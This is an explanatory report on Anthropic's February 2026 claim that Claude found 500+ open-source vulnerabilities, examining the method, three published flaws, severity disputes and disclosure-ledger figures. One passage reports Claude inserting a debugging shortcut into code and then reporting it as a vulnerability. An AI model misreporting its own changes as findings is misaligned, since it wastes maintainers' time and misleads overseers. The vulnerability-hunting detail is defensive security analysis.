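# Claude Opus 4.6 and the 500 open-source vulnerabilities Anthropic announced in February 2026

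## The announcement of 5 February 2026 and how the search was done

On 5 February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, a large language model, and announced that it had used Claude to find and validate more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to make a program do something it shouldn't, such as hand over private data or run the attacker's own code. The announcement came from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies how people might misuse the company's models in areas such as cybersecurity, according to Fortune's *Anthropic rolls out AI tool that can hunt software bugs* (2026). During 2025 the team had entered Claude in hacking competitions meant for humans. Anthropic said Claude often placed in the top quarter but trailed the best teams on the hardest problems.

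### Open-source software and its flaws

Open-source software is code that anyone may read, reuse and change. It runs in company systems and critical infrastructure, so one flaw in a popular library (code that other programs use) can affect many people. Each project has maintainers, who read bug reports, decide which changes to accept and publish new versions. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues noted in the announcement that many maintainers are volunteers or small teams without dedicated security staff.

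A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maintainers do not yet know about, and so have had no time to fix. Once a flaw becomes public it may receive a CVE, an entry in a shared catalogue of known vulnerabilities, though maintainers also fix many flaws that never get one. A flaw may also receive a severity rating of low, medium, high or critical, according to the damage an attacker could do. The rating is a judgement, so the person who found the flaw, an outside firm and the maintainer can all rate it differently.

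Anthropic's search concentrated on one class of flaw, memory corruption. Programs in C and C++ handle memory directly, and these languages do not check that a program stays inside the space it has set aside. If a program reserves 64 bytes for a user's name and then copies in 80, the extra 16 bytes overwrite whatever lies next to the name, which might be other data or an address that determines which instruction the processor runs next. This is called a buffer overflow, and an attacker who chooses those bytes can sometimes take over the program. Another common case is the use-after-free, in which a program goes on using memory it has already released. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) discussed the search for such flaws in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, a post about a later Anthropic model. The first reason they gave for hunting them was that operating systems,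 web browsers and core utilities rely on C and C++.

Security teams already searched for memory corruption automatically with fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. The better ones keep any input that reaches a new part of the code and build variations on it. Google's OSS-Fuzz service has done this for open-source projects for years. But fuzzers miss some bugs, and Nicholas Carlini, the announcement's first-named author, described some of the reasons in a March podcast interview, Security Cryptography Whatever's *AI Finds Vulns You Can't With Nicholas Carlini* (2026). Many file formats and network protocols include a checksum, a number that the program recalculates to make sure the data arrived intact. If the number is wrong, the program rejects the input before it reaches the code with the bug, and a fuzzer guessing at a 32-bit checksum has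 about one chance in four billion of being right. A language model can write a few lines of Python to calculate it. Some flaws also need an input that no fuzzer is likely to build. Carlini and colleagues reported in April that the later model had found a bug in the video library FFmpeg that appears only when a single video frame contains 65,536 separate slices, where real video has a handful.

AI systems had found vulnerabilities before. SC Media's *Anthropic* (2026) cites Google's Big Sleep agent from 2024 and 20 bootloader flaws that Microsoft found in 2025 with help from its Security Copilot. *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* reports that an AI system found three of the four CVEs that the encryption library OpenSSL announced in autumn 2025.

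### What Anthropic claimed

The announcement's central claim was that "we've found and validated more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities". Carlini and colleagues added that they had begun to report them, that the first patches were arriving and that they were working with maintainers on the rest. They described three flaws, in Ghostscript, OpenSC and CGIF, which the maintainers had already fixed. They published no list of the others, so on the day of the announcement an outsider could use the post to examine fewer than one in a hundred of the flaws.

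Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied the model, has one sentence saying the model is more useful for discovering vulnerabilities at scale. It refers readers to the blog post and does not give the figure of 500. It also explains why the company wanted a new kind of test. Opus 4.6 had solved nearly everything in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, when allowed 30 attempts at each, and Anthropic considered its existing cybersecurity tests no longer useful for tracking progress. In April, Carlini and colleagues described another advantage of real zero-days over exercises. Because the zero-days are unpublished, the model cannot be repeating an answer from its training data.

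It is less clear which model found the 500. According to the February post, Opus 4.6 found high-severity flaws in heavily tested code, some of them decades old. The post gives the total of 500 in a separate statement, that Anthropic was using "Claude", with no version number, to find and fix open-source vulnerabilities. News reports merged the two statements. The Hacker News wrote that Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 flaws, and SC Media credited the "latest Claude model" in its headline.

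Anthropic's own wording then moved in the same direction. In *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026), a product announcement of 20 February, the company wrote that its team had found over 500 vulnerabilities using Opus 4.6. It no longer called them "high-severity", and it now seemed to describe all of them as "undetected for decades", a description that applied to only some of the flaws in the earlier post. The company also said that it was still working through triage, the sorting of reports by validity and urgency, which is slightly at odds with its use of "validated" two weeks before. In March, another Anthropic post went back to crediting "Claude". Carlini, in the podcast, called the search a "somewhat old project" and said that the models had become much better since. Opus 4.6 may well have found most of the 500, but these remarks leave open the possibility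 that an earlier version found some, and Anthropic gave no breakdown by model in any of these statements.

### The search, step by step

Carlini and colleagues put Claude inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer, with the latest versions of the open-source projects. Current code matters because a bug in an old release may already be fixed. They supplied Python, ordinary command-line utilities, fuzzers, and debuggers, which let a user pause a program and inspect its memory. They gave Claude no special instructions for these tools and no custom harness, a surrounding program that would have supplied specialised knowledge of how to find vulnerabilities. They wanted to measure what the model could do by itself.

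Most of the 500 vulnerabilities came from projects in OSS-Fuzz, Carlini said in the Security Cryptography Whatever interview. These projects come with small programs, called harnesses, that pass an input to a chosen part of the code. Anthropic's researchers used the existing harnesses but ran Claude in place of the fuzzer, asking it for an input that would trigger a memory error. Carlini recalled that they ran Claude about 20 times on each harness, and that on some harnesses it found a bug in only two of the 20 runs.

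The phrase "no custom harness" needs qualifying. Anthropic gave the model no expertise in bug-hunting, but other people had already got each project to build and decided where the input should enter. OSS-Fuzz also made the test harder, because fuzzers had been attacking the same code for years. Carlini said this was part of the reason for choosing it, since nobody could object that Claude was merely the first to look. Using OSS-Fuzz also meant that some crashes could never happen in ordinary use, because the real program never passes such an input to that part of the code, and that some of the bugs were in the harnesses.

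Claude had fuzzers and debuggers but mostly read the code. Carlini found this slightly annoying and thought better prompting would have made it use the tools more. It used debuggers clumsily, restarting the program for each new command. Carlini was fairly sure Claude was not just running a fuzzer, partly because OSS-Fuzz would already have caught anything a fuzzer could easily find, and partly because he and his colleagues had read the records of its work.

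Restricting the search to memory corruption made the bugs easy to check. After a logic error, such as a login page accepting a wrong password, the program keeps running normally, and a person has to work out what it should have done. A memory error often crashes the program. When it does not, a tool such as AddressSanitizer can catch it. The compiler adds checks around the program's use of memory, and the program stops with a report as soon as it touches memory that it should not. Carlini ran the input that Claude had produced against a separate copy of the program in another virtual machine. If that copy also crashed, he counted the bug as real.

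The separate copy guards against Claude reporting its own changes to the code as vulnerabilities. In later searches of web applications, where no such crash test was available, Carlini saw Claude add a shortcut to the code for its own debugging, lose track of it, and then report it as a vulnerability. A second instance of the model, working from a clean copy, usually rejected these reports.

After the crash test, Claude critically reviewed the remaining crashes, removed duplicates and ranked them again, because not every crash is a serious vulnerability. Anthropic's security researchers then validated each first-round finding and wrote the patches by hand. As the number of findings grew, the company brought in outside researchers to help with both jobs. Carlini and colleagues wrote that they designed the process to limit false positives, since reports of nonexistent bugs were already a growing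 burden on open-source developers.

### Real bugs and severe bugs

A reproducible crash is very good evidence that a bug is real, but weak evidence that it is severe. For example, a program will crash if it tries to read from an empty memory address, but an attacker can seldom do more than cause the crash, and Carlini set such cases aside as minor. Anthropic's claim that the bugs are "high-severity" therefore depends on Claude's ranking and the human reviewers' judgement.

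Anthropic's work on the Firefox browser shows that a genuine bug is not always a serious vulnerability. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic sent 112 reports, all based on the work of Opus 4.6, to Mozilla, which makes the browser. Mozilla confirmed that every report described a genuine bug. The reports yielded 22 vulnerabilities, of which Mozilla rated 14 as high severity, or one for every eight reports. This proportion can't be applied to the 500, which had been reviewed, because Mozilla had asked for all the crashes in bulk, without individual validation. But it gives an idea of how much the review had to filter out.

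Anthropic also regularly runs its models on about 1,000 OSS-Fuzz projects, the same sort of code as in the February search. It grades the worst crash at each entry point from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control over what the program does next. Carlini and colleagues reported in April that Opus 4.6, with one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, reached tier 1 between 150 and 175 times, tier 2 about 100 times and tier 3 once. A flaw can deserve a high rating before anyone has shown how to attack it, and Carlini said the February search had found many overflows that write to memory, which are among the more dangerous kinds. The results are therefore consistent with the February claim, but they suggest that readers should not assume the 500 vulnerabilities came with working attacks.

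### What Anthropic left out

The post doesn't give the number of crashes or suspected bugs Claude produced before the filtering, or how many of them the reviewers rejected, so nobody can work out a false-positive rate. Claude would be a reliable assistant if the 500 good findings came from 600 candidates, but if they came from 50,000, it would be a source of leads that an expensive team has to check.

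Anthropic also did not disclose how many projects it had scanned, how the findings were distributed among them, or how much computing and reviewer time the search took. It gave no criteria for "high-severity" and did not say whether Claude, its own staff or the maintainers had assigned the label. It called Opus 4.6 "notably better" than earlier models at this work but did not publish a comparison of the models on the same code, or of Opus 4.6 with a fuzzer given the same budget.

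Some of these omissions are normal, because describing a flaw before the maintainers have fixed it would help attackers, and naming the affected projects could too. Aggregate figures carry much less of that risk, but the February post gives none for the 500 vulnerabilities comparable to those Anthropic published for its later model in April. In the April publication, Carlini and colleagues put the cost of 1,000 runs on the operating system OpenBSD at under $20,000 and reported that outside reviewers had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases.

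### How the press reported it

Anthropic gave the story to Axios first. In *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws*, Axios reported that Opus 4.6 had found all of the 500-plus flaws "with little to no prompting" and that an Anthropic employee or an outside researcher had validated each one. Logan Graham, head of the Frontier Red Team, described cybersecurity to Axios as a race between defenders and attackers and said he wanted defenders to have the tools "as fast as possible". He expected the models to improve much further and said he would not be surprised if using them to find flaws became the main way, or one of the main ways, of securing open-source software.

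Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities*, covered the news for Fortune the next day and put more weight on the danger that attackers could use the same ability and on the misuse safeguards Anthropic had launched with the model. Graham says in that article that the researchers gave the model the goal of finding security flaws in selected software and that it chose its own methods. Briefly's *Anthropic's newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities*, an aggregator's summary, instead describes the model as flagging flaws on its own, without having been explicitly told to look for them. This contradicts Anthropic's own description of the work and is not in Fortune's current article, though an earlier version may have included it. Neither Axios nor Nolan quoted a maintainer or an independent security researcher.

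## The three published flaws and the dispute over severity

Most public scrutiny of the three flaws took place on Hacker News, the social network Mastodon and oss-security, a mailing list about open-source security. Carlini and colleagues had not linked to the fixes, so readers had to find them. The next day a commenter called samfundev posted links to all three fixes in lebovic's *Evaluating and mitigating the growing risk of LLM-discovered 0-days* (2026), a Hacker News discussion of the announcement.

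### Ghostscript

Ghostscript processes PostScript and PDF files. According to Carlini and colleagues, Claude first fuzzed it and then read through the code, but found nothing significant. It then read the commit history, which records changes to the code, and found an earlier security fix. The fix had added a bounds check, a test that keeps a program inside the memory it has set aside. Programmers often repeat a mistake elsewhere, so Claude looked for other parts of Ghostscript that called the same function. It found one without the check and built a file that made Ghostscript crash. SC Media called the flaw a stack buffer underflow, which means that the program accesses memory before the start of a buffer.

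Some critics thought Claude had merely rediscovered the old bug. In *I'm curious to know what people think about Anthropic's claim*, a Mastodon thread by the technology journalist Dan Goodin, a user called rootwyrm accused Anthropic of taking credit for a vulnerability that the developers had already disclosed and fixed. As evidence, rootwyrm linked to CVE-2024-46956, a Ghostscript flaw from 2024. Another user, leberschnitzel, replied that Claude had used the old fix as a lead and found the same mistake, still unpatched, elsewhere.

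The release history supports leberschnitzel. In *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure*, a message to oss-security on 20 February, Joe Malcolm (2026) identified what appears to be the new fix and noted that no release of Ghostscript contained it. The latest release was from September 2025. If Claude had only rediscovered the old bug, the maintainers would have had nothing to fix. It is also doubtful that rootwyrm linked the right CVE. The apparent connection was that both flaws involved fonts, but in the linked entry "fonts" is part of the name of a Linux package, which is little evidence of where the faulty code is.

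The method is old. David Chisnall, a computer scientist, pointed out in the same thread that the tool Coccinelle can already search code for patterns resembling a known bug, and that the OpenBSD project expects anyone who finds a security bug to look for similar ones. Chisnall wrote that few projects use Coccinelle and hardly anyone pays a person to do this work because it is so expensive. Chisnall thought the work suited language models, which are good at this kind of loose matching.

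The Ghostscript flaw was real and new, but its severity is harder to judge. Anthropic described a crash but did not say whether an attacker could use the flaw to do more. The fix refers to a bug report that the maintainers have kept private, so outsiders can't read their assessment.

### OpenSC

OpenSC is software for working with smart cards, such as identity cards with a chip. Claude again tried fuzzing and manual reading without success, then searched the code for functions that often cause vulnerabilities. It found several calls in a row to one of them, `strcat`.

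`strcat` adds one piece of text to the end of another without checking that there is room. Suppose a program uses `strcat` to join a folder name, a slash and a file name in a 100-byte buffer. If the combined text is 120 bytes long, the buffer overflows. But if earlier code limits the total to 90 bytes, the same lines are harmless. Someone who searches for `strcat` therefore still has to work out how long the text can get in each place it is used.

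Carlini and colleagues wrote that Claude identified a buffer overflow in OpenSC, and that fuzzers rarely tested the line because the program reaches it only when many conditions hold. They said Claude had produced a proof of concept, an input that shows the flaw is real, for both Ghostscript and CGIF. They mentioned none for OpenSC, but said they had validated every bug before reporting it.

The maintainers did change the code. They wrote that `strcat` was "a magnet to any static analysis tools and CVEs" and that they would replace it with the "safe" `strlcat` (the quotation marks around "safe" are theirs). Static analysis tools look for bugs in code without running it. `strlcat` takes the size of the buffer as an extra argument and cuts off any text that does not fit.

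Eli Schwartz (2026), writing from an address at the Linux distribution Gentoo, quoted this remark in a reply to Malcolm titled *Re: OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues*. Schwartz took it to mean that the maintainers saw the change as pointless and made it only to stop a stream of unwanted reports. The remark fits that reading because it expresses irritation with the tools and doesn't mention an overflow, but the maintainers did not say that the report was wrong.

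OpenSC's maintainers were used to such reports. The project's commit log for 8 December 2025 contains 17 fixes by one developer, Jakub Jelen, for possible memory errors. Six of them credit reports by Matteo Marini, and the other 11 carry labels that appear to come from fuzzing. A maintainer working through that many reports might well replace a suspicious line without first checking whether anyone could exploit it.

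A researcher posting as reverseics went further than Schwartz. In dangoodin's thread, reverseics reported analysing the "first" vulnerability in Anthropic's post and concluded that it did not appear to be a vulnerability. The code used "unsafe" functions, but reverseics could find no way to exploit it. Reverseics probably meant the OpenSC flaw, because Carlini and colleagues describe `strcat` as unsafe and say nothing similar about Ghostscript, which comes first in the post.

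OpenSC is the weakest of the three published examples. Its maintainers accepted a change to the code, but the published account does not show that text long enough to overflow the buffer can reach it.

### CGIF

CGIF is a small library for creating GIF images. Carlini and colleagues wrote that it assumed compressed data would always be smaller than the original, and that Claude saw how to break this assumption. Anthropic later gave a more exact explanation in its public ledger of the vulnerabilities it has reported. According to the ledger record, *ANT-2026-G1XC2M5V · cgif* (2026), CGIF calculated the most output an image could need and set aside a buffer of that size, but the formula was incomplete.

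GIF files use a compression method called LZW, which replaces runs of pixels with numbered codes. The encoder begins with one code for each colour. Whenever it writes a code, it adds a dictionary entry for the run of pixels it just wrote plus the next pixel. If the longer run appears again, one code can stand for all of it.

In an image with 256 colours, codes 0 to 255 stand for the colours, 256 tells the decoder to clear the dictionary, and 257 marks the end. GIF codes have at most 12 bits, which gives 4,096 possible values and leaves 3,838 codes, 258 to 4095, for new entries. When the dictionary is full, the encoder writes a clear code and starts again. The limit of 4,096 values also appears in GNOME's *(CVE-2021-44648) GdkPixbuf Heap Buffer Overflow in lzw_decoder_new*, a report of a different overflow in a program that reads GIFs.

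CGIF's formula allowed for one clear code at the start, one code for each pixel and one end code. It did not count the clear codes that the encoder writes each time the dictionary fills up. For an image with P pixels and N resets:

- Space set aside: 1 + P + 1 codes
- Space needed in the worst case: 1 + P + N + 1 codes

An image of one million pixels and 256 colours, compressed as a single stream, can overflow CGIF's buffer. If no pair of neighbouring pixels occurs twice between one reset and the next, each code covers a single pixel and adds one dictionary entry. The encoder then resets about once every 3,838 pixels, or some 260 times in all. CGIF has room for 1,000,002 codes but tries to write about 1,000,262, so the last 260 or so go past the end of the buffer. An attacker could construct such an image, because 256 colours make 65,536 possible pairs, many more than the encoder needs to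 fill its dictionary. This matches Anthropic's description of the error in the ledger, where the missing term is the N reset codes.

The assumption about repeated pairs is strict. The encoder saves a code whenever one code covers two pixels, and a single saving between resets offsets the extra clear code. Even random pixels would contain enough repeats to save roughly 110 codes between resets, so neither an ordinary picture nor random noise would overflow the buffer. This helps explain why Carlini and colleagues thought fuzzers would struggle with the bug. A test could run every line of CGIF, including the one that resets the dictionary, and the program would still behave correctly.

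Programmers had made similar mistakes before. In *avcodec/gif*, Niedermayer corrected the size of the LZW buffer in FFmpeg's GIF encoder after researchers Mateusz Jurczyk and Gynvael Coldwind found that the program could access memory outside the buffer.

In the ledger, Anthropic dates the discovery of the CGIF flaw to 18 December 2025, and both the report to the maintainer and the patch to 19 January 2026. Two other details don't match the February post. Anthropic now credits the discovery to Claude Mythos Preview, a later model it described in April, but the February post was an announcement about Opus 4.6. Anthropic also states in the record that static analysis identified the flaw and that it was "not yet dynamically reproduced", meaning that nobody had triggered it by running the program. Yet in February, Carlini and colleagues had chosen CGIF as an example because the way Claude validated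 the bug and produced a proof of concept surprised them. Anthropic doesn't explain either difference in the record.

Neither difference affects the arithmetic, since the formula is wrong whichever model noticed it. But both make the record less useful as independent support for the February account, because a reader who wants to reproduce the overflow has to ask Anthropic for the input that triggers it or create one.

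### Missing CVEs, unreleased fixes and easy targets

Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who posts as GossiTheDog, complained in dangoodin's thread that Anthropic had provided no CVE numbers or links to fixes that people could use to check its examples. The criticism was fair, because the maintainers had already fixed the three flaws in public. Linking to the fixes would have revealed little, and readers found them quickly anyway.

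On 20 February Malcolm reported that none of the three flaws appeared to have a CVE and wondered whether the maintainers disagreed with Anthropic about their importance. They may have, but a missing CVE is poor evidence of that, because many fixed flaws never receive one.

CVEs can also arrive late. Another OpenSC flaw, a buffer overflow for which the catalogue credits Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, became public on 26 January 2026. The catalogue entry, MITRE's record for CVE-2026-40510 (2026), did not appear until 29 May. On the day Malcolm wrote, this flaw had no published CVE either. (The maintainers fixed it in a different change from the `strcat` one, so it is not the OpenSC flaw in Anthropic's post.)

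The CGIF case shows that CVEs track severity only loosely. Claude rated the overflow in CGIF as high severity, but the ledger record lists no CVE for it. The only CVE listed in releasealert.dev's *dloebl/cgif* is for a different bug, rated medium.

Malcolm also found that two of the three fixes had not reached users. CGIF's fix was in version 0.5.1, but those for Ghostscript and OpenSC were only in the development code. Anthropic's description of the flaws as "now patched by maintainers" was therefore true of the source code, but not of the latest official releases of Ghostscript and OpenSC.

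Other readers doubted that the work was difficult. A Hacker News commenter, tznoer, asked whether "grepping for strcat()", meaning a plain text search for the function's name, was really at the forefront of cybersecurity. The criticism is partly fair for OpenSC, because a text search would have found the same lines, and reverseics disputes Claude's account of what those lines could do. It applies less to Ghostscript, where Claude had to understand an old fix and recognise where the same protection was missing. It doesn't apply to CGIF, where the flaw was a missing term in a formula and there was no suspicious function name to search for.

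Simple searches can also go undone for years. On Mastodon, a user called bertdriehuis described rereading part of another program specifically for integer overruns and still missing several. On Hacker News, lebovic agreed with other readers that Anthropic's post read like marketing, but thought Opus 4.6 was a real improvement for security research. In lebovic's own work, the model had found a vulnerability in an AI company's public interface after more than 100 uninterrupted steps, though this is one user's account, from outside Anthropic.

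Another Mastodon user asked how widely used the affected projects were, since a severe flaw harms few people if few use the program. CGIF has only 147 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of interest, but people may use it unknowingly through other programs that include it. Ghostscript is much better known. Three examples are too few to show where the other flaws were. Readers in the same thread also asked for the missing false-positive rate, but it wouldn't affect whether these three flaws are real or severe.

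### Why a real bug may not be a severe one

Severity depends on whether an attacker can deliver the input that causes a crash, and on what the attacker gains. A PDF that crashes Ghostscript on a laptop wastes a few minutes of one person's time, but on a server that converts documents for thousands of customers, it might interrupt the service for all of them.

Severity ratings vary widely for Carlini's other OpenSC flaw. To exploit it, an attacker must physically insert a specially made smart card or USB device that returns a web address longer than 118 bytes. Security teams usually score flaws from 0 to 10 using CVSS, in which scores below 4 are low and scores of 7 or more are high or critical. The CVE entry gives this flaw 3.8 under one version of CVSS and 1.0 under a newer one. Amazon Linux's *CVE-2026-40510* (2026) scores it 6.8, near the top of the medium range. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-40510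 opensc* (2026) also rates it medium, and none of the three sources disputes that the overflow exists.

Anthropic's ledger has separate fields for severity ratings from Claude, an outside security firm and the maintainer. All three rated CVE-2026-40528, a later OpenSC finding, as low severity. According to Anthropic's record, *ANT-2026-GSDN3H7W · opensc* (2026), the program copied data from a profile, a type of configuration file, into a 32-byte buffer without checking the data's length. Trail of Bits, the outside firm, reviewed the finding, judged it a real flaw and reported it to the maintainers.

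One likely reason is that the flaw is hard to exploit. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-40528* explains that the attacker has to supply a malicious profile and have it loaded while someone is setting up a smart card. A person who can replace that file may already have considerable access to the computer. All three assessors considered the flaw minor even though it has a CVE and involves a buffer overflow, the same type of error that Anthropic reported in OpenSC and CGIF in February.

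The ledger often contains less information. A third record, Anthropic's *ANT-2026-2BX2DMM1 · opensc*, concerns another unchecked copy in OpenSC, and its maintainer field is blank.

| Flaw in Anthropic's ledger | Claude | Security firm | Maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGIF, LZW buffer | High | None recorded | None recorded |
| OpenSC, profile data (CVE-2026-40528) | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenSC, `rtecp_cipher` | Medium | Medium | None recorded |

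The ledger's only rating of the CGIF flaw comes from the model that Anthropic credits with finding it. Anthropic describes a plausible attack in which someone sends a picture to a service that converts it to GIF. But the attacker would have to control the pixels almost exactly, and a service that resized the picture or reduced its colours first could easily introduce the few repeated pairs that prevent the overflow. A high rating is defensible for a service that leaves the pixels unchanged, but hard to justify for a program that only makes GIFs from its owner's pictures.

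## Reporting the flaws and the load on maintainers

Five days before Anthropic announced the 500 vulnerabilities, the curl project ended its bug bounty, which had paid outsiders for finding security flaws since April 2019. curl is a tool and library for transferring data over the internet. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimated in *curl up 2026 summary* that it has perhaps thirty billion installations. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), he described the closure as an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". He later wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that junk submissions, which he called "AI slop", had grown intense during 2025 and early 2026.

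A chatbot can write a plausible report of a nonexistent overflow in seconds, but a maintainer has to read the code to be sure that the overflow isn't there. Maintainers of other projects complained of the same problem in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), a March article about reports written by autonomous AI agents. curl also tried moving its reports from the bounty platform HackerOne to GitHub. Stenberg called this a mistake in *curl security moves again* (2026), and the project moved back to HackerOne in late February.

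Around March, the reports to curl improved, but there were more of them. In a May post quoted in *26th May 2026* (Willison, 2026), Stenberg wrote that curl was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025, and that their quality was "way higher than ever before". A good report can take more work than a bad one, because the team must also write a fix and warn users. Deciding what counts as a vulnerability takes time too. In a weekly email of 18 April, Stenberg wrote that he had confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the next release, then changed his mind and classed it as "just a bug".

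### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic responded in February by having people check the findings before reporting them and by supplying patches. Under its policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a human researcher generally confirms each finding before Anthropic reports it, and the report includes a candidate patch where Anthropic has one.

Coordinated disclosure also needs a deadline, commonly 90 days. The finder reports a flaw privately, and if the maintainers do nothing by the deadline, the finder publishes it so that users can protect themselves. Carlini and colleagues warned in the February announcement that 90-day windows might not work given how many bugs language models find and how quickly. A maintainer with forty reports needs more time than one with a single report, but a longer wait gives others more time to find the same flaw.

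In March, the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants to help maintainers deal with the influx of reports. According to the Atlantic Council, the donors were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, GitHub and AWS.

### Six flaws in Ghostscript

Anthropic's *ANT-2026-QA1CT79B · ghostscript* (2026) documents one report from start to finish. Anthropic credits the discovery to Mythos Preview and logged it on 29 March, so it probably does not belong to the February 500. On 5 April the security firm Trail of Bits, which Anthropic had hired to check findings, wrote to Ghostscript's maintainers about six buffer overflows. The firm's researchers had confirmed all six and rated them high severity.

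For each overflow, the report included an input file that triggered it and a candidate patch. A maintainer could build Ghostscript with OSS-Fuzz's tools and run one command to see AddressSanitizer report the error, then apply the patch and rerun the command to check that the error had gone. A false report would waste much less of a maintainer's time this way, because the maintainer need not trust the description. The test doesn't show how severe the flaws are, and the record has no severity rating from the maintainers.

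The maintainers acknowledged the report the same day and released a patch on 21 May, 46 days later. Anthropic made the details public on 17 August, almost three months after the patch and later than its policy suggested. The policy then in force allowed 90 days from the report, which ended on 4 July. *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) points out that the policy also called for a wait of about 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. That period ended on 5 July. The delay probably did little harm, since users could already install the fix.

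### The dashboard and the ledger

Anthropic opened a public dashboard of its open-source findings on 22 May. The next day Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, sent the figures to the oss-security mailing list. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) noted that "disclosed" on the dashboard meant reported to maintainers, not made public.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
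|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Share of reviewed findings judged real | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of these, sent without an outside firm's check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before anyone checked it. By 2 November outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966, about one in six, and judged 6,009 to be real. Anthropic (2026) calls the resulting 94.2% the true positive rate. The rate measures how often the firms agreed that a bug was real, so it includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because no attacker could normally reach the code. Because the firms concentrate on findings of high or critical severity, the rate may not hold for the 31,590 candidates they had not reviewed.

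Anthropic sent nearly two-thirds of the reported findings, 3,225 of 5,087, straight to maintainers without this check, and warns that they may include false positives. Garrity wrote in June that the unvalidated reports had gone to maintainers who asked for them. But Anthropic wrote in November that it sends some findings directly and "also" does so when maintainers request it, which leaves unclear whether all the recipients had asked.

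Findings are also held up after human review. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers by that route. Some of the rest are duplicates, and Anthropic says it has held back many others because of limited capacity.

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched rose from 6% in May to 12% in November. Anthropic defines "patched" in two slightly different ways. On the dashboard, it means that maintainers have created and released a fix. In Anthropic's glossary, *About this dashboard* (2026), it means only that a patch "has landed", which could include fixes that are in the development code but not yet in a release, like those for Ghostscript and OpenSC in February.

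None of these totals can confirm the February claim, because they cover findings by several Claude models from 1 November 2025 onwards and Anthropic does not mark which ones belonged to the 500. Its credits to particular models may also be unreliable. On the May version of the dashboard, Anthropic wrote that it began using an early snapshot of Mythos Preview for this work in February 2026. But it credits the same model with the CGIF flaw, found in December 2025, so at least one of those statements is wrong or incomplete.

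A ledger below the totals lets readers check some of what Anthropic publishes later. Each entry starts as just a date and a hash, a string of 128 characters that a program calculates from a document about the finding. Changing one letter of the document produces a completely different string, and nobody can practically recover the text from the string. Anthropic adds the severity ratings once it has sent the report, and the project's name and the type of bug when the disclosure window closes. Anyone can then calculate the hash again and see whether it matches.

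A match proves that Anthropic has not altered the document since publishing the hash. It doesn't prove that the bug is real, and it is weak evidence of when Anthropic found it, because the dates come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the date the hash appeared in the ledger. The document can also be nearly empty. The one for the Ghostscript batch has no description, code location, reproduction steps or test input, and its title describes only one of the six flaws.

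### VulnCheck's criticism

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, keeps a public list of CVEs that credit Anthropic. In April, soon after Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws with the later model, VulnCheck counted 40. By 9 November there were 442, about 0.5% of all CVEs published that year, and attackers were known to have used two of them. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity wrote that the ledger marked 217 of Anthropic's 37,966 findings as fixed, and called this a "staggering failure".

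That comparison is misleading because maintainers had not received most of the 37,966 candidates, and some candidates will turn out not to be bugs. Maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 findings Anthropic had reported. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's article with the dashboard and found some of the criticism justified and some based on a misreading. Cornelißen also noted that the public figures omit whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products.

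The difference between 217 and 629 is harder to explain. The 629 figure includes every reported flaw that Anthropic believes maintainers have patched. The 217 figure seems to include only patched flaws whose details are public, and those details come out later, as they did for Ghostscript. But a 45-day wait cannot account for the whole gap. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, recorded 421 patched flaws on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger in early September. If Anthropic had published each flaw 45 days after its patch, the ledger should have shown about 421 by November, but it showed 217. Either Anthropic is holding back details for much longer than 45 days, or it is slow to update the ledger. It is unclear from Anthropic's definitions which explanation is right.

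Garrity also objected that the true positive rate had risen while the ledger accumulated 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. He took the duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the bugs first. But Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate as an entry for the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. A withdrawn finding may have been retracted, matched to a known issue, or given a new hash after Anthropic edited its details, so the withdrawals, like the duplicates, are not a count of false reports.

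The duplicates did make work for maintainers, though. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), Anthropic said in October that it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports in bulk to maintainers who wanted them. By 2 November, the dashboard's count of direct reports had dropped to 3,225 because Anthropic had stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings. The drop is about the same size as the number of duplicates, so many of the duplicates were probably in the bulk reports, and some projects must have received reports of the same bug more than once.

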